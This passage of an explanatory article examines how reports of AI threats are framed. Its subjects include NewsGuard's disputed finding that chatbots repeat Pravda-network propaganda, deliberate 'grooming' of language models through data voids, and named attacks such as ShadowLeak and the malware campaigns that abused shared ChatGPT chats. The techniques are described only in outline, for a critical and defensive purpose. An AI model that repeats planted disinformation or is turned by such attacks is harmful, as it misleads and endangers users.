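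In the retest, 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, but almost all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible connection to the network, though a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without citing the source.

### Manipulation or missing information

Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the Pravda network was deliberately "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories. Alyukov and colleagues instead blamed data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, including NewsGuard's, and none came from the questions about well-known claims.

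These explanations are compatible, because someone can fill a data void on purpose. Thomas Germain did this with his article about hot dogs. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research organisation ISD, describes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but think it unlikely in this case, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin stories in bulk, whether or not the Western press has covered them. Asking chatbots questions can show which sources they use, but it cannot establish what the owners of those sources intended.

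NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign requests as "a feature, not a bug", because some people approach chatbots with false assumptions or bad intentions. It adds that later tests will give different results because fact-checkers publish corrections and AI companies update their products. NewsGuard offers prompts to researchers who ask for them.

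This defence justifies the test well, but the headline less well. Companies need to know how their chatbots respond to propagandists, but most readers would take "33 percent of the time" to describe ordinary use. The point about timing is fair, because the retest took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, and some of the chatbots may have improved.

The 5 percent figure is not universal either. It comes from 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked repeatedly, and they call their work preliminary. Both teams asked only about false claims, so neither percentage describes chatbots' answers in general. There is still good evidence that the problem exists. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) separately found Pravda material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

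### What publishers gain

Security companies publish research partly to attract customers. Kaspersky's first recommendation to Mac users is to install anti-malware software, and it links to its own. Malwarebytes ends its article with an invitation to download its software. Huntress advises companies to look for unusual behaviour on their computers, which is close to the service it sells. This advice may be sound, but the companies would gain little by telling readers that a threat was minor or that they could avoid it for free by changing a habit.

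NewsGuard has a similar interest because it offers AI companies red-teaming services that use a method like that of its audits. Sadeghi, who now works at another company, Alethea, restated the one-in-three result in a later research summary. Academic researchers have incentives too, since overturning a well-known statistic attracts more attention than confirming it. These interests justify checking the methods but not assuming that the findings are false.

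Names such as ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and CoSnitch also help companies publicise their work. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) reports that Push Security called its discovery "LLMShare". When an attack has no CVE number, a name lets people search for it and be fairly sure they are discussing the same thing. But a name can also make a variation on an old method look like a new kind of attack.

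The companies whose products attackers exploit usually say much less than whoever discovered the attack. In its statement to IT Brew about the AMOS adverts, for example, Google did not say how many accounts it had suspended or how long the adverts had run. A company may be brief for a good reason, since details of a repair can help the next attacker, but being brief also lets it avoid describing its own mistakes. As a result, journalists often have only the discoverer's version.

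Corrections may not reach the people who read the first version. Huntress's post still attributes the AMOS links to manipulated search rankings, and Engadget's article still contains its mistake about the chatbots. The retest of NewsGuard's figure appeared seven months after the audit, when the original headlines had already circulated.

### The case for publishing early

Waiting for a complete account would have done harm, because the AMOS adverts were already infecting people. Huntress gave away little by describing the criminals' method, since they already knew it. But publishing the details of a flaw like ShadowLeak before OpenAI repaired it could have taught thieves how to use it.

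Publicity may also have sped up the removal of the AMOS links. Huntress reported the links to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Google stopped showing them while The Eclectic Light Company was preparing its article. It is unclear from the timing whether Google acted because of the private report, the news coverage or its own checks. The evidence that publicity helped is clearer for PromptArmor's finding, because OpenAI had not seen the report until PromptArmor published an article about it.

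Early warnings also reached people who could still avoid the attack, and they were useful even when some details were wrong. The Engadget article, for example, ended with sensible advice about pasting commands. Huntress also correctly predicted that attackers would use the method more widely. In September 2026, Palmer reported on "Plus 5.6", another campaign that combined a ChatGPT feature with a command for users to paste.

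A first report can be early and careful if it separates what its authors observed from what they suspect. Huntress could have published on the same day and said that it did not yet know whether the links were adverts.

### Effects on what people believe

There is little evidence on how such coverage affects the public, and most of it is indirect. Alyukov and colleagues cite research published between 2019 and 2024 that links alarm about disinformation to lower trust in the media, more scepticism towards credible content and greater support for repressive policies. But this research concerned political disinformation and accusations of "fake news", not chatbots or malware. Someone who reads that hackers tricked ChatGPT might become more careful with commands, stop using chatbots or soon forget the story.

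Alyukov and colleagues also point out that most research relies on artificial experiments. They want AI companies to publish aggregate data on how people use chatbots, because without it researchers have a hard time telling how many people ask the kind of question that produces a false answer.

Advice to check a claim can backfire. Alyukov and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* study that found searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. A search will not help much if most of the results repeat the same false story.

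### Questions to ask of a first report

These cases suggest several questions for anyone reading about a new attack:

- What did the researchers actually repeat? Huntress repeated a search, not an attack on a chatbot.
- How many independent investigations are there? Ten articles about one company's post are still one investigation.
- What is the percentage a percentage of? NewsGuard's 33 percent included answers to malign requests, and Radware's 100 percent for ShadowLeak left out its early failures.
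- Does the number count people who were harmed, or only visits to a page?
- What did the victim have to do? Even a zero-click attack may work only on people who have connected their email.
- Has anyone used the attack outside a test?
- What did the company repair, and who checked? A repair may stop only one version of an attack.
- Would the advice still work if a detail turned out to be wrong? Refusing to run a stranger's command helps whether or not an advert led to the page.
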